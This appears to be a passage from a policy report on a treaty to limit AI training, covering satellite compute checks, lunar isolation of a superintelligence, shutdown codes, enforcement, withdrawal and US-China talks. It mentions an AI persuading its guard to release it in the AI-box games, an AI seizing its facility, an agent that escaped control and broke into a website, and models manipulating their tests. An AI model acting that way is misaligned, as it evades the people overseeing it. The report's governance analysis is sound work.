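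Inspectors on the ground could still estimate the size of a satellite's solar array, which limits how much computing it can do because a satellite can't draw power from a hidden cable. SpaceX's planned Starlink V3 satellite has a 257-square-meter array that supplies about 50 kilowatts, enough for 36 H100s if they used all of it. Radar and telescopes should be able to measure Starmind satellites, which would be 70 to 75 meters in size (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). These measurements would give inspectors an upper limit on power but not on computing speed, because newer chips do more with each watt.

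### Five clauses for computers in orbit

An AI agreement would have to do most of its checking before launch. Its section on satellites could contain these clauses:

1. **Inspection before launch:** No party allows the launch of a satellite with more than 16 H100-equivalents until foreign inspectors have counted its chips and communication links and sealed it.
2. **Registration:** Before launch, the registering country reports the satellite's chips, power supply, links, owner and ground stations. It later reports any customer that rents more than 16 H100-equivalents.
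3. **Telemetry:** A sealed device sends signed readings of power use and link traffic to the registering country and the treaty's inspectors every hour.
4. **Shutdown:** The chips run only while they have a permit from the ground, which expires after 24 hours. The registering country and the inspectors must both sign it.
5. **Expansion:** Nobody adds chips, joins satellites together, increases the capacity of their links or transfers control to a foreign company without fresh approval.

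Inspections before launch needn't reveal a company's model, because the company can upload the weights once the satellite is in orbit. The number of satellites is a bigger problem. To meet its deadlines, SpaceX might have to launch 400,000 between late 2035 and late 2038, or 365 a day. At that rate, inspectors would have to work at the factory and open a random sample. If one satellite in 100 carried undeclared chips, opening 300 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They would probably miss a single rigged satellite, so they would also need to compare the number of chips delivered to the factory with the number installed.

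Keeping a register of AI chips in orbit is easier when old satellites burn up in the atmosphere, because inspectors can track their descent and remove their chips from it. SpaceX has asked to leave some retired satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun, and the FCC has put off deciding whether to allow this. Inspectors would have to keep counting the chips on those satellites until they had evidence that the satellites could no longer run.

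An expiring permit is safer than an off switch because it stops the chips when contact is lost, while an off switch fails if the command doesn't get through. Starmind will send most of its data by laser and keep radio for backup and emergency commands, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The radio channel could carry permits if the lasers failed, but an enemy could shut down the satellites by jamming both. In 2026 Iranian jamming disrupted more than 80 percent of Starlink's data packets before SpaceX adapted. A permit that lasted a week would be harder to block but would give a forbidden project more time.

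The part that checks the permit should control the chips' power supply, and nobody should be able to change that part from the ground. Li and colleagues updated software on an orbiting satellite and could restore the previous version. That is useful for fixing faults, but an operator could use the same method to remove a limit. Governments will dislike letting foreign inspectors switch off their satellites, especially military ones, and may insist on exempting the military ones. The treaty would then need a separate limit on how much computing power military satellites could carry.

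The expansion clause matters most for designs like Starcloud's, which would attach 40-megawatt modules to a central structure. One module could power roughly 28,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day. A treaty could also treat Google's closely spaced satellites as a single monitored facility, and restrict other operators to slower links as long as training depends on fast ones.

### Who would enforce the clauses

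Most of this work could go to bodies that already exist:

| Body | Before launch | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| National AI regulator | Licenses the operator and registers the chips | Signs permits and checks telemetry |
| Radio regulator, such as the FCC | Requires a working shutdown channel | Suspends the license after a violation |
| Launch regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration | Refuses a launch without an inspection certificate | Refuses further launches after a violation |
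| Launch firm | Checks the seals and rejects undeclared computers | Reports where it released each satellite |
| Space agencies, such as NASA and ESA | Advise on seals and sensors | Help track satellites and measure their solar arrays |
| Treaty inspectorate | Counts the chips | Signs permits and compares telemetry with outside observations |

American agencies would need new powers to do this. The FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, and it would probably say the same about AI training. In March 2026, the Office of Space Commerce proposed a voluntary certification process for new kinds of space activities. Shi and Christensen note that the House of Representatives hasn't advanced a bill that would let the office regulate these activities.

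SpaceX can't be the main safeguard either, because it would build, launch and operate Starmind, and it has owned a frontier AI developer since it acquired xAI. Its checks on other companies' satellites would be useful, but someone else would have to check SpaceX's satellites.

### Isolating a superintelligence on the Moon

Some writers have suggested going further and keeping a superintelligence on the Moon. The idea is informal, and none of the treaty proposals described above includes it.

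The best argument for putting AI computers on the Moon is that it is hard to reach. Thieves couldn't break in, and an AI that took over its facility would have no factories, power grid or people nearby to exploit. A spacecraft takes about three days to get there, so other governments would have some warning of an attempt to remove equipment. They would also have the right to visit under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty.

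A superintelligence on the Moon is useful only if people can communicate with it, and a signal from there reaches Earth in about 1.3 seconds. In 2013 NASA sent data from lunar orbit at 622 million bits a second. At that speed, a model with a trillion one-byte weights could reach Earth in under four hours. A much slower link would prevent this, but the same link would protect the weights just as well in a bunker on Earth.

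A slow link can also carry enough text to persuade someone. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI in a text chat and both times persuaded the person guarding it to let it out. Two games between people are weak evidence, but they didn't depend on where the AI was. Putting the AI on the Moon could even make unauthorized conversations easier, because a radio signal from there can reach about half the Earth, including people outside the treaty, while a cable leads to one place.

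The builders would also have to decide where to train the system. If they trained it on Earth, the superintelligence would exist here before anyone isolated it. To train it on the Moon, they would first have to land the equipment. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, needs around 140 megawatts. At the 40 kilograms per kilowatt that Turyshev uses for satellites, its mass would be 5,600 tonnes, about 13 times that of the International Space Station. At most sites, the cluster would also need a way to keep running through two weeks of darkness every month.

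The Moon's distance would hinder thieves, but it would also delay anyone trying to shut down a computer there. A shutdown command would arrive in 1.3 seconds. If it failed, a repair crew or a missile would take days to arrive, even with a rocket ready to launch. A guarded building on Earth with an equally slow connection would provide much of the same protection, and its staff could reach the power switch in minutes.

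## Responding to violations, withdrawing and ending the agreement

A company working at record speed can build a large AI data center in about four months, and a company that already has the chips can start a forbidden training run the same day it decides to. The parties to an agreement therefore have to decide in advance how they will respond to violations. They also need rules for withdrawing from the agreement, and for lifting the limits if AI becomes safe enough.

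### Six responses

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for the first two responses in this table. The other deadlines are suggestions, chosen so that the parties could go from a complaint to sanctions in about two weeks.

| Response | Who should decide | Evidence needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Any party | A specific concern | Acknowledgment in 36 hours, answer in 5 days |
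| Challenge inspection | The council, without the accused | Credible information that the answer doesn't explain | Access within 24 hours |
| Loss of chip supply | The treaty's technical staff | A refused inspection or missing chips | 1 day |
| Sanctions | The council, without the accused | A violation that inspectors have confirmed, or continued refusal | 1 week |
| Disabling hardware | At least two governments | A forbidden run in progress, or a site that stays closed after sanctions | Hours |
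| Force | Governments prepared to use it | Two independent kinds of evidence, after everything else has failed | None |

The draft lets an accused party vote in the Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centers or reject the proposed inspectors. Yet any party with "credible evidence" may sabotage or attack a forbidden project on its own authority, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. In a dispute between the two countries, each could impose its own sanctions, but they would have no joint step between asking a question and using force.

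The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it within 12 hours, and the accused state has no vote. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in practice. An AI agreement could copy this rule and keep the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, which would discourage harassment.

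Two weeks is fast enough to catch a data center under construction, but too slow to stop an existing one from crossing the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach in seven hours. The parties could therefore let the accuser have a suspect site switched off for 72 hours while inspectors travel there. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, three idle days at a site of that size would cost $14.4 million. The parties could require the accuser to pay this if the alarm turned out to be false, which would make frivolous accusations expensive.

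### Why one alarm isn't enough

Most alarms could be false even if the detection methods are good. Suppose that analysts examine 200 suspicious sites a year and that two of them are secret AI projects. Their method flags 95 percent of the real projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent sites. On average, it will flag 1.9 real projects and 9.9 innocent sites, so only 16 percent of its alarms will be correct.

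| Checks that a site has failed | Chance that it is a real project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 percent |
| 2 | 78 percent |
| 3 | 99 percent |

These figures assume that the checks are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Two intelligence agencies relying on the same informant would count as one check. A single alarm can justify a question or an inspection, but a government that bombed a site because of one would usually hit the wrong target. However, requiring three failed checks would miss about 14 percent of real projects, because they would pass at least one.

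### Denying chips to outsiders

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let only parties to the agreement own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Plan A would enforce a similar rule through chip suppliers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both countries would audit the deliveries.

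The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best precedent for treating outsiders this way. Its parties had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They later restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside lost suppliers and customers. Finke counts 197 ratifications and no withdrawals.

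Trade limits weren't the only reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, and China and India joined within the next two years. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. An AI agreement would need an equivalent reward, such as access to existing models, because a country without AI chips has no good substitute for them.

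An AI agreement could ban trade in both directions, as the protocol does. Parties would refuse to sell chips or rent computing power to outsiders, or to buy AI services from them. This would put strong pressure on a country with no chip factories. It would put much less pressure on China, which makes its own chips, and would not affect chips that an outsider already had.

The agreement would also need an exception for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but might be unable to join because China claims it. The Montreal Protocol let its parties trade with a non-party that kept to the limits and reported its data. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, even though it doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

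Governments that control the chip supply could abuse this power by citing vague safety concerns to hold back a commercial rival. The treaty could prevent some of this abuse by stating exactly what a country must do to get its supply back, and by requiring deliveries to resume within a fixed time once inspectors confirm that it has done so.

### Shutdown codes and data centers abroad

Plan A would let the United States and China disable each other's new data centers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's new chips could need a regular code from the United States to keep working, and new American chips a code from China. As a cruder safeguard in case someone got around the codes, the United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's data centers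 instead of firing missiles at places such as Northern Virginia, though the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo wants the arrangement to help the two countries avoid a world war.

The threat is meant to ensure that a country gains nothing by cheating. If a country's compute grew as fast as Forethought expects the world's to grow under Plan A, losing everything it had built since the deal would leave it with about 1 percent of its compute in 2033. But the threat would deter China more than the United States, because China would have been catching up during the deal. If both lost their new chips, they would fall back on older chips in storage, and the United States would regain its ten-to-one lead. China would therefore make its own position in the next race much worse by punishing an American violation.

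Forethought also doubts that disabling data centers would be enough. By the 2030s a country could have factories and robots able to replace them quickly, so its rival would have to destroy those too, which would mean destroying most of the country's economy. A third power would complicate matters. If Europe had some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop a European project on its own.

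As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb violators without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm. Shutdown codes are safer because stopped chips can be restarted once the parties settle the dispute.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before they reach this point. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critique also warns that a government could use the codes for other purposes. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China could gain an advantage by shutting down AI in both countries. One of Plan A's authors replied that they left the rules open on purpose, and that openness about research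 plus a mutual threat would still be better than today's situation. Even if that is true, leaders would probably want to know the procedure before giving a rival this much power over their economy.

Putting data centers in third countries reduces the risk but also shifts some of it to the hosts. For example, China might have to send troops into Mongolia to seize an American data center there. Kokotajlo says the parties should pick willing hosts, which could gain part ownership and a say in how AI develops. Letting the host's own staff shut the site down would be safer still, because foreign soldiers would not have to cross the border.

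### When governments use force

Scher and colleagues rely on outside measures. If sanctions fail, or in an emergency, any party could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or carry out military strikes. That party would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would agree in advance not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

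The draft bases this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and building a data center isn't an armed attack. A country outside the agreement also wouldn't have promised not to retaliate.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the pro-ban book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that enforcing a ban could require military force. It recommends making this threat very clear beforehand so that nobody miscalculates, and cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent is discouraging because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strike. Similarly, an air force could destroy a data center without knowing whether somebody had already copied the model weights.

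Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a data center in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Governments would therefore use force mainly against weaker countries. The draft gives those countries little protection, because the United States and China could each veto a finding that their own attack was unjustified. An independent panel could review the evidence instead, before the attack if there was time, and order compensation for mistaken attacks. The great powers would be reluctant to accept such a panel, but without one, weaker countries would have good reason to stay out of the agreement.

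A halt could also include Plan A's codes. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, shared licensing of chips, and data centers in third countries as ways to discourage withdrawal, but leave them out to keep the draft's deterrence to a minimum. Codes would make more sense under a halt than under Plan A, because the parties would depend on AI that grew far more slowly and would lose less by switching it off. Governments could also use the codes before resorting to missiles.

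### How arms treaties end

Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment to see how they end. None specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would no longer be needed. They mostly set a duration and a procedure for a single state to withdraw.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan's notice in 1934 ended it for everyone |
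| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | It expired in 2009 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, or longer if the state is at war | Nobody has left |

Most supporters of limits on AI want to lift them eventually, so an agreement needs criteria for deciding when to do so. Nuclear treaties don't need such criteria because nobody expects nuclear weapons to become safe.

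Even if the agreement has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave if all the parties consent, or if an unforeseen fundamental change has transformed the state's obligations. Finke thinks it might count as such a change if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

### When to relax the limits

Finke compares several conditions for raising a limit on training compute, using four tests. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether the limit would rise only once the danger had fallen. The others are how much freedom a condition leaves to states, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

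| Condition | Accuracy | Freedom for states | Ease of verification | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term ends | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Experts agree, or researchers reach safety milestones | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |

A fixed term is simple, but reaching the end date doesn't show that lifting the limits is safe. Companies that expected the limits to end could spend the last year buying chips and preparing for a race, so the parties might need stricter limits towards the end.

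An expert council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the limits. But the parties might disagree about which risks matter. A government worried mainly about unemployment could reject the advice of a council that studied only AI escaping human control. Governments would also hesitate to let a council decide when their companies could resume development.

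Milestones for relaxing the limits would give researchers a definite goal, such as a capable model whose behavior they could fully explain or whose safety they could prove. Many developers think such proofs are out of reach, and an easier milestone might not be enough to show that a system is safe. In Finke's example, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful questions, and none got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test, its parties would have relaxed the limits too early.

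A record without serious incidents would be even weaker evidence, because it would come from the less capable models that the treaty allowed. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends combining these approaches. The limits would last five years, and the parties would set up an organization at the start to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

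This gives the parties time to learn before they commit to a test. But if the limits lapse at the deadline unless everyone agrees to extend them, a single government that wants to race can end them by refusing. The treaty could instead continue automatically for the extra two years unless the parties voted to end it. That would favor governments that never wanted to relax the limits, but the others could still use the withdrawal clause.

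Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date and a review conference every three years, but a veto by the United States or China could keep its limits in place for decades.

### Four months' notice or twelve

The recommended notice period of four months is based on how long it takes to build a data center. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has been well behind the members. It obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, which in this example is roughly what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run, and starts building a data center to house them. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier data center in about four. A longer notice period could leave the members bound by the treaty while the outsider trained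 its model.

Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. The figure depends on build times staying the same and on members being unable to predict or prevent the outsider's expansion. A treaty with a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP might need an even shorter period, because 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in 29 days and fit in an ordinary building. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

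Scher and colleagues want a 12-month withdrawal period because they are worried about the departing state. During that year, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or let inspectors make them permanently unusable. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty helps explain why they want more than a letter announcing withdrawal. But if China had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, it would have to remove or disable about 7,700 a day to finish in 12 months, or 23,000 a day to finish in four. A small country might comply under pressure, but neither China nor the United States is likely to give up or disable its chips while its rival keeps its own.

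### What could happen in 120 days

Suppose a party gives four months' notice of withdrawal and starts building a data center for 100,000 H100-equivalents, using chips from its own factories. The table applies if the party matches the record for construction speed and the agreement contains the inspection and reporting rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Day | The party that is leaving | The other parties |
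|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives notice and starts building | Stop chip deliveries and request inspections |
| 1–5 | Admits inspectors and explains its plans | Count and seal its existing chips |
| 14 | Could move chips, if it announced the move on day 0 and got approval | Refuse approval |
| 30 | Has a large construction site with power equipment | Impose sanctions and decide whether to start building too |
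| 90 | Is installing chips, and owes an updated register by now | Compare the register with factory records and decide whether to disable the site |
| 120 | Finishes the data center and leaves the agreement | Lose the right to inspect |
| 121 | Passes 10²⁴ FLOP after seven hours of training | Can still use sanctions, shutdown codes or force |
| 149 | Completes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Have a finished data center only if they started by day 29 |

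If the other parties started building on day 0, they could finish on the same day as the withdrawing party. If they spent the first month negotiating, they would finish building on day 150, a day after the withdrawing party had completed its run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They might need to prepare sites and power connections while still trying to persuade it to stay, although it could take those preparations as proof that the race had resumed.

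The timeline assumes that the party keeps its promises until it leaves. If it had 100,000 H100-equivalents in existing data centers, it could expel the inspectors on day 1 and pass 10²⁴ FLOP that evening. Sanctions would be far too slow, so the other parties would need to be able to switch off the chips remotely. Notice of withdrawal should therefore automatically shorten the life of each shutdown code, for instance from a week to a few hours, so that the chips would stop soon after the inspectors were expelled.

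## Getting from today's talks to a binding agreement

No government has accepted a limit on AI training, let alone shutdown codes. The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The United States and China recognized in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Presidents Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But direct engagement on AI safety was frozen for two years, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump and Xi agreed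 to new talks in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

The first session took place in New York in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by China's state broadcaster. Putting AI under the trade talks involved senior officials quickly, but it also makes the AI dialogue depend on a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

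Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement in Washington a few days later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) closely matches the Chinese text published by Xinhua, but calls AI "super intelligence". Both texts include promises of a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

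Neither text defines an incident. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the talks would also cover AI agents that escape control. Those descriptions would cover different events. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian statistics website, for example, had escaped control but hardly threatened national security. As of 17 November, the governments hadn't said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

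### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the leaders met again, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told the summit that AI's harmful elements needed careful management, but that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific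 safety mechanism in the Chinese account of the meeting.

The most concrete result came from Bessent the next day, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). A ship's automatic missile defenses would break the first promise but perhaps not the second, depending on what counts as major. Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI but not this military agreement, so a drafter would need both governments to put the agreement in writing.

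Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, which requires a license, was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few of them. The presidents still met, which suggests that the two governments can discuss safety while they fight over chips, though they haven't yet tried to negotiate a limit during such a fight.

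It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November exchange. Two days before the presidents met, neither government had announced a date, but the new Board of Trade had already met by video on 13 November, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least name the people who will respond on the channel.

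### What the wider forums have produced

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses the evidence but doesn't prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only civilian AI, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel could still give treaty drafters an account of the risks that was not written by the US or Chinese government.

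In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. A year later, at Shanghai's AI conference, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards. The organization appeals mainly to countries that want help acquiring AI, but providing that help places no limits on anyone. The United States is unlikely to accept a treaty under this organization. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September accord that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

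At the first in a series of AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later summits focused more on innovation and economic benefits. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, and the New Delhi declaration a year later was voluntary. The summits' most useful result for a treaty is probably the network of national AI institutes that grew up around them, because the institutes employ people who can test models.

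The talks closest to a negotiation are about weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could still block the result. Even a strong text would cover how armies use AI but not the training of superintelligence.

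### From confidence-building to limits

The September accord has no means of verification or enforcement, so Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that it isn't arms control. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps that made rivals less secretive and reduced the risk of an accident leading to war.

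Confidence-building measures have sometimes grown into binding limits. In 1975, in Helsinki, 35 countries agreed to give notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986, in Stockholm, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections they couldn't refuse. In 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact limited their tanks and artillery in Europe. Fifteen years of practice helped by giving Mikhail Gorbachev's government something to build on when it wanted a deal, but his arrival in power in 1985 probably mattered more.

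Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, doubts that trust has to come before an agreement. The two governments disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI, but neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or build its own successor. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on which work would slow or pause if those signs appeared. Cheating only has to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

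The steps below draw on both ideas. The early ones build confidence without limiting anyone, and limits come only after inspectors have shown they can detect cheating. The numbers are suggestions.

| Step | Complete when | Stalled when |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions | Both governments classify the same 20 past incidents separately and agree on at least 18, and staff answer surprise drills within an hour | One government learns of an incident from the press, or drills go unanswered |
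| Shared testing methods | Two national teams test the same model separately and get matching results | Meetings produce presentations but no joint tests |
| Verification trials | Each side's inspectors catch 30 hidden training runs out of 30 | Hosts allow tours but won't let anyone try to cheat |
| Chip declarations | Totals match factory and customs records, and random visits turn up no large undeclared site | A government gives a total without locations, or won't explain a discrepancy |
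| First limits | The limit is law in both countries and has stopped or changed a real project | Governments raise the limit whenever a company gets close |
| Wider membership | Parties control every advanced chip factory and 99 percent of AI chips | Many countries join, but not the ones with chips |

**Incident definitions** take few resources to write and reveal few secrets. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarized by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Washington and Moscow also set up their channel before defining its use. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but didn't promise to report accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon until 1971. Their operators tested the line every hour. Drills would matter at least as much between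 Washington and Beijing, since China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

**Testing methods** are harder to share, because a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is itself dangerous information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. The two governments could choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and each have a team test it on the same 400 tasks. Chance alone would rarely make the two pass rates differ by more than 7 percentage points. A bigger gap would probably mean the teams were running the test differently, and they would have to find out why before either could rely on the other's results.

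**Verification trials** have a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified it for 16 years, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure one of its blasts. They then agreed on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

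A trial of AI inspections could use one small data center in each country. The host would try to hide forbidden training runs among ordinary work, and visiting inspectors would try to find them. The trial could include 30 hidden runs, since inspectors who catch only 90 percent of such runs would have just a 4 percent chance of finding all 30. It should also include permitted workloads, because otherwise inspectors could pass by reporting every workload as forbidden.

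IFP wants the US government and industry to prepare for this at home through a consortium that would provide hardware for experiments, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center. IFP would also use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability. This work should start alongside the incident definitions, since it will probably take the longest.

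**Chip declarations** would be hard to separate from the dispute over export controls. If Beijing declared the chips that had been smuggled into China, Washington could use the list to find and punish the suppliers, so Beijing would have a strong reason to omit those chips. The United States could promise not to use declarations to enforce its export laws against past sales. Some smugglers would then go unpunished, but a register missing hundreds of thousands of chips would be useless for setting limits. The two sides could exchange national totals first, and locations once they had agreed on protection against military use of the list.

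**The first limits** could be conditional. IFP proposes that governments identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous, and at what level. A company that passed the threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff from that research into safety work or products. A treaty could make this shift mandatory. Wagman's list of warning signs includes AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, and sudden jumps in computing power. A conditional limit is easier to accept than a cap because it restricts nothing if the danger never appears. But a government whose company was ahead would be tempted to delay declaring that the threshold had been passed. Inspectors should therefore make the measurements, and the research should pause automatically once the threshold is passed.

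The limits would also need legal force. Trump or a successor could ask both houses of Congress for a simple majority instead of seeking the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 for a five-year interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. This route is faster, and a five-year term would suit a first limit that the parties expected to revise.

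**Wider membership** comes last in the table, but governments that matter to the chip supply should join the talks when declarations begin. The Financial Action Task Force offers one model for bringing in the other countries. It sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. Its members, including the United States and China, review each other's compliance and publish lists of countries with weak controls, which banks treat with caution. Chipmakers and cloud companies could use a similar list to identify countries that let developers hide.

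### Would talks help China catch up?

The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent calls American laboratories' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. On this view, China gains from every month of talks, either by learning from American experts or by persuading American companies to slow down.

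Countries give away little in the early steps. Past incidents and open-weight models are already public, and no one slows AI development until inspectors have passed their trials. The United States can also keep its chip controls during the talks, as it did in November. Testing is the most likely way for sensitive information to leak, because a good measure of an ability helps a developer improve it. The testing teams could keep their most sensitive questions private and compare only methods and scores.

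Beijing is also suspicious. Asia Times reported before the Washington summit that Chinese commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI and thought it wanted talks because it feared losing. Two governments that suspect each other of stalling are more likely to keep talking if both can see that each meeting has completed a task. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. It sees the two countries beginning to converge on AI safety but says their governments need to move quickly.

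Unofficial contacts can help when official ones stop. CISS has worked with Brookings since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Scholars can't commit their governments to anything, but they can prepare definitions that officials later adopt.

### Rules made by two powers

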